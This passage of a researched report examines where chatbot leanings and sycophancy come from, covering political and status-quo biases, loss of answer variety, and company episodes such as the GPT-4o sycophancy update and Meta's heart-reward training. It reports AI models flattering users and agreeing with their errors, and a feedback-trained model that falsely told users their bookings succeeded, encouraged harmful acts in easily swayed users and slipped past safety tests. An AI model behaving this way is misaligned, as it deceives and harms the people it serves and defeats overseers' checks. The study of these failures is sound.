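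The researchers wrote 24 such scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%. They presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Only 6.2% of the variation depended on the chatbot, so this leaning is much more widely shared than the partisan ones.

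The researchers found no strong sign of the pattern in advice about recipes or home heating. A habit of answering "no" would also produce the same result in the turbine example, where the chatbot in effect says no to both introducing the pause and repealing it.

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* describes a University College London study in which models tended to say no both when asked whether to leave a call to help a roommate and when asked whether to stay on it. The models also preferred inaction more than people did, according to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, so there may be two leanings, one towards saying no and one towards inaction, that often lead to the same answer. In Barmettler's 48 referendums, Grok voted no on 45 and Mistral's model on 40, at similar rates for progressive and conservative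 proposals. These votes could reflect either leaning, because a no vote usually leaves the law as it is.

If the pattern holds for our town, chatbots will tend to tell residents who ask about closing the main street to leave it open, and then to keep it closed once the council has closed it. This would make existing decisions harder to reverse everywhere, without pushing all towns toward the same decision. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes says that favouring the status quo may suit proven medical advice, but that change is needed on climate.

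### Whose country and culture

There is less evidence on national and cultural leanings, and it is less consistent. EHN's *AI-generated climate solutions tend to favor small policy changes over bold action* summarises a study in which four chatbots' answers about nine environmental problems favoured Western scientific perspectives and largely ignored indigenous and local knowledge. Similarly, Wright and colleagues found that answers about several countries reflected the English Wikipedia more than the local one.

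However, *AI and Climate Change Discourse*, by Locatelli, Dutenhefner and colleagues, compared models with an international survey on climate change and found no significant bias toward particular demographic groups. Both findings could be right, because opinions about climate policy are different from knowledge of local remedies.

Chatbots also adjust to the user's country, though not always by enough. In the Waterloo research, they recommended electric cars more often to people who said they were from Norway than to Canadians, but in both cases less often than the cars' share of sales would suggest.

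A chatbot's answers can depend on the language of the question. In Barmettler's test, GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four of Switzerland's national languages on 98% of referendums, but Mistral's model did so on only 50%. Barmettler also cites a study in which Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, refused to answer 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian and 19% of those asked in English.

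Barmettler found no difference between Chinese and Western models on the Swiss questionnaire, but cites other researchers who found that Chinese models favoured centralised government and Western models favoured liberal democracy. A questionnaire about Swiss minimum wages and taxes may not cover the subjects on which those models differ.

### Where the leanings come from

Two studies suggest that the political leaning many companies' models share comes at least partly from training after pretraining, although the companies also pretrain on much of the same text, which could contribute. According to Barmettler, a 2025 study by Faulborn and colleagues found that models were near the political centre after pretraining and moved left when developers trained them to follow instructions. Santurkar and colleagues had found earlier that RLHF moved models' opinions toward those of liberal, higher-income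 people.

These comparisons suggest that the leanings come from the later stages of training, but the evidence may be weaker than it looks. A model fresh from pretraining is bad at filling in questionnaires, and haphazard answers average out near the middle. *Navigating the digital spectrum* raises this concern about very small models, which may appear centrist only because they barely respond to the content of the questions. A leaning could therefore come from the web text but be detectable only once the model has learned to answer questions.

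Later training also combines several influences. Paid raters bring their own opinions, which preference training can amplify. The reward model can add a leaning that no rater asked for. Fulay and colleagues (2024), at MIT, trained reward models to prefer true statements to false ones and found that the models also tended to give higher scores to left-leaning political statements. Comparing a chatbot before and after later training doesn't show which of these influences caused a change. *PoliticsBench* (2026) rightly says that understanding of where political bias originates is limited.

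The evidence that company decisions shape these leanings is stronger, because models trained on similar text now behave so differently. In the 2025 user ratings, both Democrats and Republicans saw xAI's models as the second most left-leaning. By October 2026, Grok was picking Republicans in 92% of its answers. The tests are too different to measure the size of the change, but a rightward shift in web text would probably have affected other companies' models too. Chalmers University of Technology notes that Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own views.

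Anthropic has taken a different approach since early 2024. It rewards Claude for answers that fit a written list of character traits, one of which is that nobody should be able to identify it as conservative or liberal. The company also uses the system prompt to tell Claude to avoid offering political opinions that users haven't asked for. Pradhan and colleagues' results for the newer Claude Sonnet 5 are consistent with these rules. The model reached no verdict in about 88% of its policy replies, and even under forced choice it took a strong position on only 4% of the questions.

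Web search can introduce a leaning after training. Bot Mutiny reports that in Convovo's test, Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, for 23%. Grok may have chosen those sources because it already leaned right, so they didn't necessarily cause the leaning.

None of this research traces a political, status-quo or cultural leaning to feedback from ordinary users. The documented effects of users' ratings are on a chatbot's tone and its agreement with the user. No company appears to have published political tests comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained with users' ratings.

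If feedback were steadily strengthening chatbots' political lean, newer models should lean further than the ones they replaced. Barmettler compared 12 pairs of older and newer models, and six moved in each direction. This is only slight evidence against a feedback loop, because a comparison this small could easily miss a slow drift, and companies may be correcting for it.

### A shared leaning or a mirror

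A chatbot with a fixed leaning pushes all users the same way, while one that mirrors each user's opinions can drive them apart. Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, tested five early chatbots, including ChatGPT, for mirroring. They rewrote 333 tweets about climate change, abortion, feminism and atheism as plain statements of opinion, sent them to the chatbots, and labelled the replies. The chatbots agreed 3.02 times as often as they disagreed, with a range from 1.63 to 6.22.

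A leaning towards the causes could explain some of that agreement. The statements included 199 that favoured the causes and 134 that opposed them, so a chatbot that always took the favourable side would agree about 1.5 times as often as it disagreed. The least agreeable chatbot was barely above that ratio, but the average was 3.02, which is too high for a fixed leaning in this direction to explain fully.

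Törnberg and Schimmel separated the two more clearly by changing only the asker's stated identity. They used the 500 survey questions that most divided Democrats and Republicans, and added a sentence such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| Who is asking | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | 70–77% |
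| A progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| A conservative Republican | 14–43% |

Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models which answer the questioner wanted to hear. When the prompt didn't say who was asking, the models named the Democratic option 75% of the time. Asked to describe the questioner, they usually guessed a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that the left-wing lean in standard tests arises partly because the models mirror a questioner they assume is left-leaning.

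The table doesn't prove this idea, though it may well be partly right. A model that already sides with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions has little room to move further left, so the lopsided shift would appear even if the models assumed nothing about the asker. Some models may also have treated the sentence as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. The experiment does show that the same model can score on the left or the right depending on one sentence about the user.

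Newer models still mirror their users, though to different degrees. A study in *Science* found models 49% more likely than people to affirm a user's existing view, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*. In a test recorded by the AI Incident Database, researchers asked about the climate while posing as a conventional user and as a conspiracy-minded one. Grok gave the conventional user reasonable information but endorsed conspiracy theories to the other, while Meta AI gave both similar answers. Mirroring can affect what models say about facts as well as opinions. BusinessGreen's *'Sycophantic by design'* (2026) reports a study by UNESCO and University College London in which popular models quickly abandoned established climate science when users objected.

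Pradhan and colleagues measured leaning and mirroring separately in six newer models. They scored each reply from −4 to +4, with positive scores for the side the model had picked when forced to choose. Suppose a model scores +3 when the user leans towards that side and −1 when the user leans the other way. The average, +1, measures the model's own leaning, and half the difference, 2, measures how much it mirrors the user. On public policy, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Ministral 14B mostly followed the user. Grok 4.6 favoured its own side more, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer mostly declined to reach a verdict.

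Users would have trouble noticing the model's influence. Across all 220 questions, which also covered moral dilemmas, manners, software and the authority of AI, replies one-sidedly criticised the user's position 46% of the time when the user leaned against the model's preferred answer, and 16% of the time when the user agreed with it. In 85% of the critical replies, the model didn't disclose its own view.

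Ministral, the model that agreed with users most, still had a leaning of its own. Its replies followed the user almost perfectly, so the leaning didn't show in them. Pradhan and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal numbers, to detect which side Ministral would pick. On policy questions the probe was right 88% of the time, compared with 53% for the baseline. A later update could therefore make the model's answers show a leaning it already had.

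## Training experiments: what preference data does to variety and agreement

To find out which part of training produced a habit, researchers compare a model before and after a stage of training, or train copies that differ in only one respect, because testing the finished chatbot can't isolate the cause. These experiments confirm that preference training can narrow a model's answers and make it more agreeable. But a model can also lose most of its variety before preference training, when it is trained to imitate example answers. It can also become more agreeable after preference training, when it is given a description of its user.

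### Ten good reviews for every book

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) compared models' output with the kind of human writing the models had probably learned from. The paper defines "generative monoculture" as output that varies less than that writing.

The researchers took 742 books from Goodreads, a site where readers post reviews, and picked ten long reviews of each. They had models write up to ten reviews per book and used a program to label every review as positive or negative. Three of the models had the same pretraining. One had no further training, one had supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and one had RLHF.

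| Who wrote the reviews | Training after pretraining | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| People | – | 2.8% |
| Llama-2 | None | 5.9% |
| Vicuna | Supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% |
| Llama-2-chat | RLHF | 82.1% |

Pretraining can't explain the differences between the three models. Vicuna and Llama-2-chat are harder to compare, because different teams trained them on different data. But Wu and colleagues note that Kirk and colleagues, using other measures, also found less variety after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning. The three models are now several generations old. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, from the same period, wrote only positive reviews for every book.

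The reviews lean towards praise and are also homogeneous. Probably no rater wanted a chatbot to praise every book. Wu and colleagues suspect that people's general preference for positive text carried over to book reviewing, where it does harm. Asking Llama-2-chat to write as a particular person helped somewhat, cutting the share of books with only positive reviews to 58.1%.

In programming, the same narrowing was partly an improvement. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet solve 100 easy problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The models' correct solutions were so alike that plagiarism software gave them very high similarity scores, while the human solutions scored zero on every problem. But the models' solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct as people's, ran faster and used less memory. The researchers worry that if many companies use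 near-identical code, they may share its security flaws.

### A preference for the familiar

Raters who share no opinions could still narrow a model's answers by preferring text that sounds familiar. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference typicality bias and cite psychological research suggesting that people judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

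Their test used HelpSteer, a public dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness.

1. The researchers picked 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating.
2. They used two models fresh from pretraining to calculate how probable each answer's wording was, averaged over its tokens (words or pieces of words). More probable wording counts as more typical.
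3. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model to see whether the more typical answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

An answer one standard deviation more typical than the other had 1.42 or 1.47 times the odds of getting the higher rating, depending on the model used to measure typicality. This raises an even chance to about 59% or 60%.

But equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organised answer probably has more predictable wording than a muddled one, so the raters may partly have been rewarding clarity. *Verbalized Sampling* also reports that, across four datasets, five models that had only been pretrained gave the preferred answer the higher probability in 52% to 62% of pairs. This is weaker evidence about people, because one of the datasets contains choices made by GPT-4.

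Under the standard formula for the trained model, this bias narrows the model's answers by raising the old probabilities to a power of 1 + (strength of the bias / beta). Zhang and colleagues' lower estimate of the strength is 0.57. With beta at 0.1, the power is 6.7, and a model that starts out giving the more familiar of two answers 60% of the time ends up giving it 94% of the time, even if raters see no other difference between the two.

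But they estimated the bias from the average probability per token, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For a reply of 100 tokens, the same bias gives a power of about 1.06, which raises 60% to 61%. So typicality bias could decide what a model says when someone asks it to name a US state, and matter much less in an essay. The evidence that raters have the bias is stronger than the evidence for the paper's claim that it plays a central role in the loss of variety.

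If the bias does matter, it would push rival chatbots in the same direction. Two companies' raters probably find mostly the same phrases familiar, even though they may disagree about closing a street to cars, and models trained on similar documents will also assign those phrases high probability.

### Which stage loses the variety

As with OLMo, outsiders can test Tulu 3, an open model with 70 billion parameters, after each stage of its training. *Verbalized Sampling* scored the variety of its answers as 100% minus their average similarity. The score was 22.5% after pretraining and 5.3% after direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that learns from people's choices without a separate reward model. Some of the drop happened before DPO, during supervised fine-tuning. Some of it may also be harmless, since a model that has only been pretrained often gives off-topic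 answers.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that the stage at which variety collapses differs even between two versions of the same model. Both versions, Think and Instruct, went through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. During supervised fine-tuning, Think lost an average of 62% of its original variety across 15 tasks, while Instruct lost 38%. Instruct's variety collapsed later, during DPO. Think had little variety left to lose by then, and DPO made its answers slightly more varied on three maths and coding tasks.

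The paper's explanation for Think's early loss is that its example answers came from just two teacher models. If that's right, a company can make its chatbot much more uniform without consulting anyone's preferences. Two companies that copied the same teachers would also get similar chatbots. (The teachers may have had preference training of their own, so people's tastes could still have played a part at one remove.)

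Other results point more clearly to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After preference training, models gave answers that all meant the same thing to between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. That isn't necessarily bad for factual questions. The paper also cites Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a stock story about a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. This evidence is unusually direct because it links a habit to the training documents that produced it.

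*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which a model should spread its answers evenly over several options. More than 94% of the calls produced the same option. On some prompts, the odds in favour of the most common option were over a million to one. Doubling the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, would still leave odds of about 1,100 to one, so a user can't fix the problem by turning it up. The paper attributes the lack of variety to training models to follow instructions.

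Preference training often reduces variety, but some models lose more of their variety before this training than during it. Answers can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that, depending on the model and the dataset, they can be more varied than the data they are supposed to match.

### How a taste for agreement grows

Shapira and colleagues, who showed mathematically how training amplifies a model's agreement with users' mistakes, also identified which preferences start the process. When a user states something false, the reward model learns whether to favor agreement from how raters choose between a reply that agrees and one that corrects the user. Comparisons between two agreeing replies, or between two corrections, don't provide this information.

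If the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply are positive on average across these pairs, a reward model that can reproduce the raters' choices exactly will give agreeing replies higher rewards on average. Light training on these rewards then makes the chatbot agree more. Stronger training usually increases the effect, though a few replies with extreme rewards can reverse it.

This average can be negative even when most raters prefer the agreeing reply in most pairs. Suppose 60% of raters prefer it in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth it endorses something so dangerous that 99% prefer the correction. The average is then just below zero, so gentle training would slightly reduce agreement.

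Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions and either added a hint of the user's mistaken belief or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. The corrections scored higher on average on most prompts, but the agreeing replies did so on roughly 30% to 40%, and this share was similar across reward models.

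The researchers then had a model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased agreement with the user's mistake on prompts with a tilt towards agreement and reduced it on the others. This matches the theory, although the experiment only selected among replies and didn't retrain the model. They also found that a model agreed with mistakes more often after RLHF than before.

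Collecting ratings from both sides of a debate wouldn't cancel this bias, because it favours whichever side the user is on. Shapira and colleagues propose penalising agreement when the user is wrong, just enough to keep agreement from rising during training. They calculated the penalty but didn't train a model with it.

They also conjecture that raters reward agreement more when they wrote the question themselves, because someone who holds a mistaken belief will tend to prefer a reply that shares it. Nearly everyone who taps a thumbs-up in a chatbot is judging a reply to their own question, whereas paid raters often judge replies to other people's.

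### Real users, AI judges and user profiles

In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta looked for the sources of agreement in three places. They counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for a correction or a caveat. Earlier studies often counted all agreement, including agreement with people who were right.

They started with three public datasets of human preferences and used a language model to grade how agreeable each answer was. The gap in the table is the share of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they chose the less agreeable one.

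| Preference data | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, false claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, as if they had written the request | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The overall gaps were small, and ties were the most common result in all three sets. Much of the preference was also reasonable, as the gap was over 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena when users made correct factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the popular explanation that chatbots flatter us because raters like flattery.

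The +23.4 points in the Chatbot Arena column are the main reason not to dismiss that explanation. Chatbot Arena's votes come from real users and resemble thumbs-up ratings more than the other two sets do. Its overall gap was also larger when the stakes were high (16.3 points, against 7.8 when they were low). This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, though the three sets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions to raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues only examined the choices here, and didn't train a model on any of the three sets to see how agreeable it became.

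They did train models with an AI judge in place of human raters. They looked for values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic answers. They then had Anthropic's Claude Opus write grading instructions for 20 of these values. The instructions for social harmony told the judge to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each value, they trained one copy of Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, with a judge that emphasised the value and another with a judge that favoured its opposite.

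After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 1.7 at step 500 and 3.0 at the end. The paired copies differed only in the judge's instructions, so this is good evidence that emphasising the values caused the increase. But the effect was modest, and the values had been chosen to produce it. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions.

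The largest effect came from giving models a profile of the user, without any training. Some chatbots keep notes about a user and read them before answering. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user directly before that user's question, and inappropriate agreement rose by 7.0 points on average. It rose in every model, by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The effect shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the question.

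So a chatbot can become more agreeable towards a person from one conversation to the next without a company collecting any ratings. Anyone looking for a feedback loop would have to rule out this explanation first. The profiles were synthetic and the questions were designed to invite agreement, so the 7-point rise doesn't measure how often chatbots agree with real users when they shouldn't.

### Thumbs-up from simulated users

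None of these experiments trained a model on users' reactions to its own replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did, with language models playing the users. Each round had three steps:

1. Simulated users talked to the current model and gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
2. The researchers trained the model to make replies like the approved ones more likely and replies like the rejected ones less likely.
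3. The new model talked to simulated users in the next round.

The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly every case. Within a few rounds, it learned harmful ways to please the simulated users. It agreed with their political views, however extreme. When a flight-booking tool failed, users disliked hearing about the error, so the model told them the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. In therapy-style conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, because they rewarded support.

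It's unrealistic to assume that every user would reward such advice, so Williams and colleagues also ran the therapy conversations with only 2% of users easily swayed, while the rest gave good ratings to sound advice. The model learned to use background information about each user to tell the two groups apart, and it encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% while advising everyone else properly. In the main version, the background information included hints that the person was gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, but the researchers report that the model could also learn from other differences between the groups.

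An average rating would hide this. Suppose 80% of ordinary users approve of the model's replies before and after training, while approval among the easily swayed 2% rises from 20% to 90% because the model has started telling them what they want to hear. Overall approval rises from 78.8% to 80.2%, so the company sees a slightly more popular chatbot, although the whole increase comes from the users being harmed.

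Standard safety tests also missed the bad behaviour. When 2% of users were easily swayed, the trained model scored the same as the original on tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Those tests use general questions without the cues that trigger it. To find it, a company would have to read the replies given to particular kinds of users, including replies that got a thumbs-up.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, and neither was reliable. They first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to three-quarters of the total, which improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm in the therapy conversations. They also had another model remove harmful conversations, which often helped. In the booking task, though, with this filtering the model stopped lying about bookings and instead discouraged users from booking, which is harder to detect.

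Although one model learned from everyone's ratings, its answers to different users could move further apart, as with other kinds of sycophancy.

### Small models and users who never change

Williams and colleagues got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters, but all their users were simulated and may have been easier to please than real people. Every therapy conversation also concerned a problem on which bad advice could win approval, and such conversations would be a much smaller share of a general chatbot's traffic. That is only partly reassuring, because the researchers saw little sign of the effect fading when fewer than 2% of users were easily swayed.

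Companies also combine user ratings with other rewards, as Meta did with hearts, whereas Williams and colleagues rewarded their model mainly with simulated thumbs. That probably makes their results more extreme than a careful company would get. But a leading company's model is far more capable than Llama-3-8B and might find subtler ways to win approval.

The bigger gap in the evidence on feedback loops is that the users in these experiments never changed. The preference datasets recorded people's choices only once. Williams and colleagues retrained their model over several rounds, but their simulated users' tastes stayed the same throughout. The experiments can therefore show a model adapting to its users, but not users adapting to the model, which a feedback loop also requires. Testing that would mean following the same people through several retrainings, over months or years, and comparing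 them with a second group whose chatbot never learned from them.

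## Company records: what happened when chatbots were trained on mass user feedback

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, an experimental Twitter chatbot that talked like a young American, and users changed how it talked in less than a day. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had promised Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Within hours, Tay began repeating racially and politically charged remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users and apologised two days after the launch.

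Tay's users misused it on purpose. The users who helped make ChatGPT sycophantic in April 2025 had only rated answers they liked.

### The GPT-4o update

Before the April update, OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions of GPT-4o, each trained slightly differently. They picked a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some users. Users preferred the answers of the winning version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries's *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

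HH combined several changes, including fresher data, a different way of using ChatGPT's memory of past chats, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A new reward signal can weaken the influence of an old one even if nobody lowers the old one's weight. Suppose a shopkeeper tells the chatbot that closing the main street will bankrupt every shop in town, and the chatbot can either agree or correct the exaggeration. The main reward scores the correction 0.3 higher, but the thumbs reward scores agreement 0.5 higher. If the starting model is evenly split and beta, the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model, is 0.1, the main reward alone produces a correction 95% of the time. Adding the thumbs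 reward at a weight of 0.5 cuts that to 62%, and a weight of 0.7 cuts it to 38%. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI hasn't published its own, but the example illustrates how corrections can become much rarer even while they still have a higher total score than agreement.

Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In a later experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, a short user profile made GPT-4o Mini much more agreeable, which makes this explanation more plausible.

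OpenAI published this account on 2 May, a week after the release, and called it an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler explanation from inside the company, where teams examined the components of HH and concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. The two accounts are compatible, but neither describes the obvious check of retraining HH without the thumbs reward to see how much of the sycophancy went away.

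### Why the tests passed it

OpenAI ran HH through offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions and don't involve users. The results were generally good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to make launch decisions measured sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so they were unlikely to detect a chatbot being too nice to ordinary users.

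The A/B test had a different weakness. It counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn good ratings. A model trained that way tends to do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved.

The clearest warnings came from staff who talked to the model. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team thought HH felt off. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were more worried about the change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Perhaps that discussion never made it into the formal test results. OpenAI decided that positive signals from users outweighed its testers' doubts, and later said this was the wrong decision.

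The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started immediately. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

It's unclear why people liked HH in the A/B test and hated it after the release. One possibility is that people enjoy compliments at first but find them irritating when they're repeated. This fits OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, which blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Another possibility is that most people did like HH, and the complaints came from a vocal minority of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. In that case the ratings measured popular taste accurately, and the mistake was to treat popular taste as the goal. OpenAI hasn't published the data that would show which explanation is right.

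### The rollback and its limits

Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The previous version, known as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company kept GG because it didn't want to lose its gains in maths, science and coding.

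GG came out in late March, so the reward that OpenAI added in April can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy. Earlier versions may still have learned from user ratings in some other way. In its first statement, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, and in its longer account it called April's reward "additional."

OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would add sycophancy tests, and allow problems with a model's behaviour to block a launch even when the A/B results looked good.
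- Hands-on testing would count for more, and some updates would first go to volunteers who wanted to give feedback.
- In training, it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.
- Users would get a choice of default personalities.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction seems like the most direct fix, but whether it works depends on how the company measures satisfaction. If it counts how often people come back, HH would have passed, at least over the length of an A/B test. A choice of personalities would make ChatGPT less uniform, but it could let people who enjoy flattery choose more of it.

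Average ratings can also miss serious harm to a few people, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiments with simulated users. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. Nobody has shown that the thumbs reward caused any of these cases, but an A/B test that averages over everyone would be a poor way to find such cases.

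In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking, but some users found it cold. By October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was warning staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. So even if OpenAI had removed thumbs ratings from training, users' tastes would still have influenced the chatbot because the company needed to keep its users.

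### Hearts and goodbyes

Meta's experiment with hearts is better evidence of cause and effect because Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model identically except for the weight on the heart reward. They tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
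| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, even a million prompts leave a lot of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase is 0.7% to 19%, so the true effect could be close to zero. For the larger increase, it is 19% to 37%. Both intervals should probably be somewhat wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

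The paper's introduction says the 28% increase came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is generous. Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at about 4% for the lower weight and 16% for the higher one, but percentages of a reward score don't mean much because the score has no natural zero. The Bradley-Terry formula is more informative. By that formula, a gap of 0.25 means that raters would prefer the original model's reply to the most heart-driven model's about 56% of the time, and to the lower-weight model's about 52% of the time.

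Safety violations, measured on a separate set of prompts, rose by about 1.4 percentage points at the lower weight and 1.3 at the higher one. Some of this may be chance, since violations should have risen more at the higher weight if hearts were steadily reducing safety. Still, some loss was to be expected, because people rarely give a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, even when it should refuse, and so the reward model learned to give low scores to good refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter such cases out of its training data, but this hardly helped, and they relied on the separate safety reward instead.

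The goodbyes show how a reward model can treat a correlation as a cause. People often give a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to have one. The reward model learned to associate farewells with hearts, so the chatbot trained on it learned to say goodbye. At the higher weight it produced lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and when one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. A heart-trained model answered a simple greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

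Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. The resident who wants advice about closing the main street could get a cheerful answer instead of being asked whether they own a shop there.

It's unclear whether people were better off with the extra hearts. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to stay. When the share of hearts among a user's first-day reactions to messages was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher. But the most successful version raised the rate of hearts by only 0.028 points, which would increase the odds by about 0.02% even if hearts caused people to stay. The paper doesn't report how many people in the A/B test came back.

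The reward model was also poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. The replies became more positive and had more exclamation marks, but didn't get longer. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. These results fit a change in the chatbot's manner better than a change in its claims about the world, though the researchers didn't test its opinions.

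### Fifteen versions of Meta's characters

Han and colleagues studied one round of training, while Nie and colleagues describe 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters, which users create and chat with for entertainment and companionship. Meta tested the first seven versions mainly in-house and released the other eight to the public, starting with V8 in August 2024.

Each version helped produce the training data for the next:

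1. Meta logged conversations with the current version and removed those that failed its privacy and safety filters.
2. It discarded near-duplicate prompts and limited any one character to 3% of the conversations.
3. Paid annotators compared possible replies and chose the more engaging ones. A reward model learned from their choices.
4. Engineers trained a new version with that reward model, partly on prompts from recent conversations.
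5. They compared the new version with the old one in a seven-day A/B test.

Meta measured the breadth and depth of engagement. Breadth is roughly the share of days on which the average user chatted, and depth is how much people chatted if they did so at least once during the week. The table also shows how often the reward models scored the new version's reply above the old one's, first on prompts from the public and then on prompts from internal testers.

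| Version | Breadth | Depth | Preferred, public prompts | Preferred, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | +0.05% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| V14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

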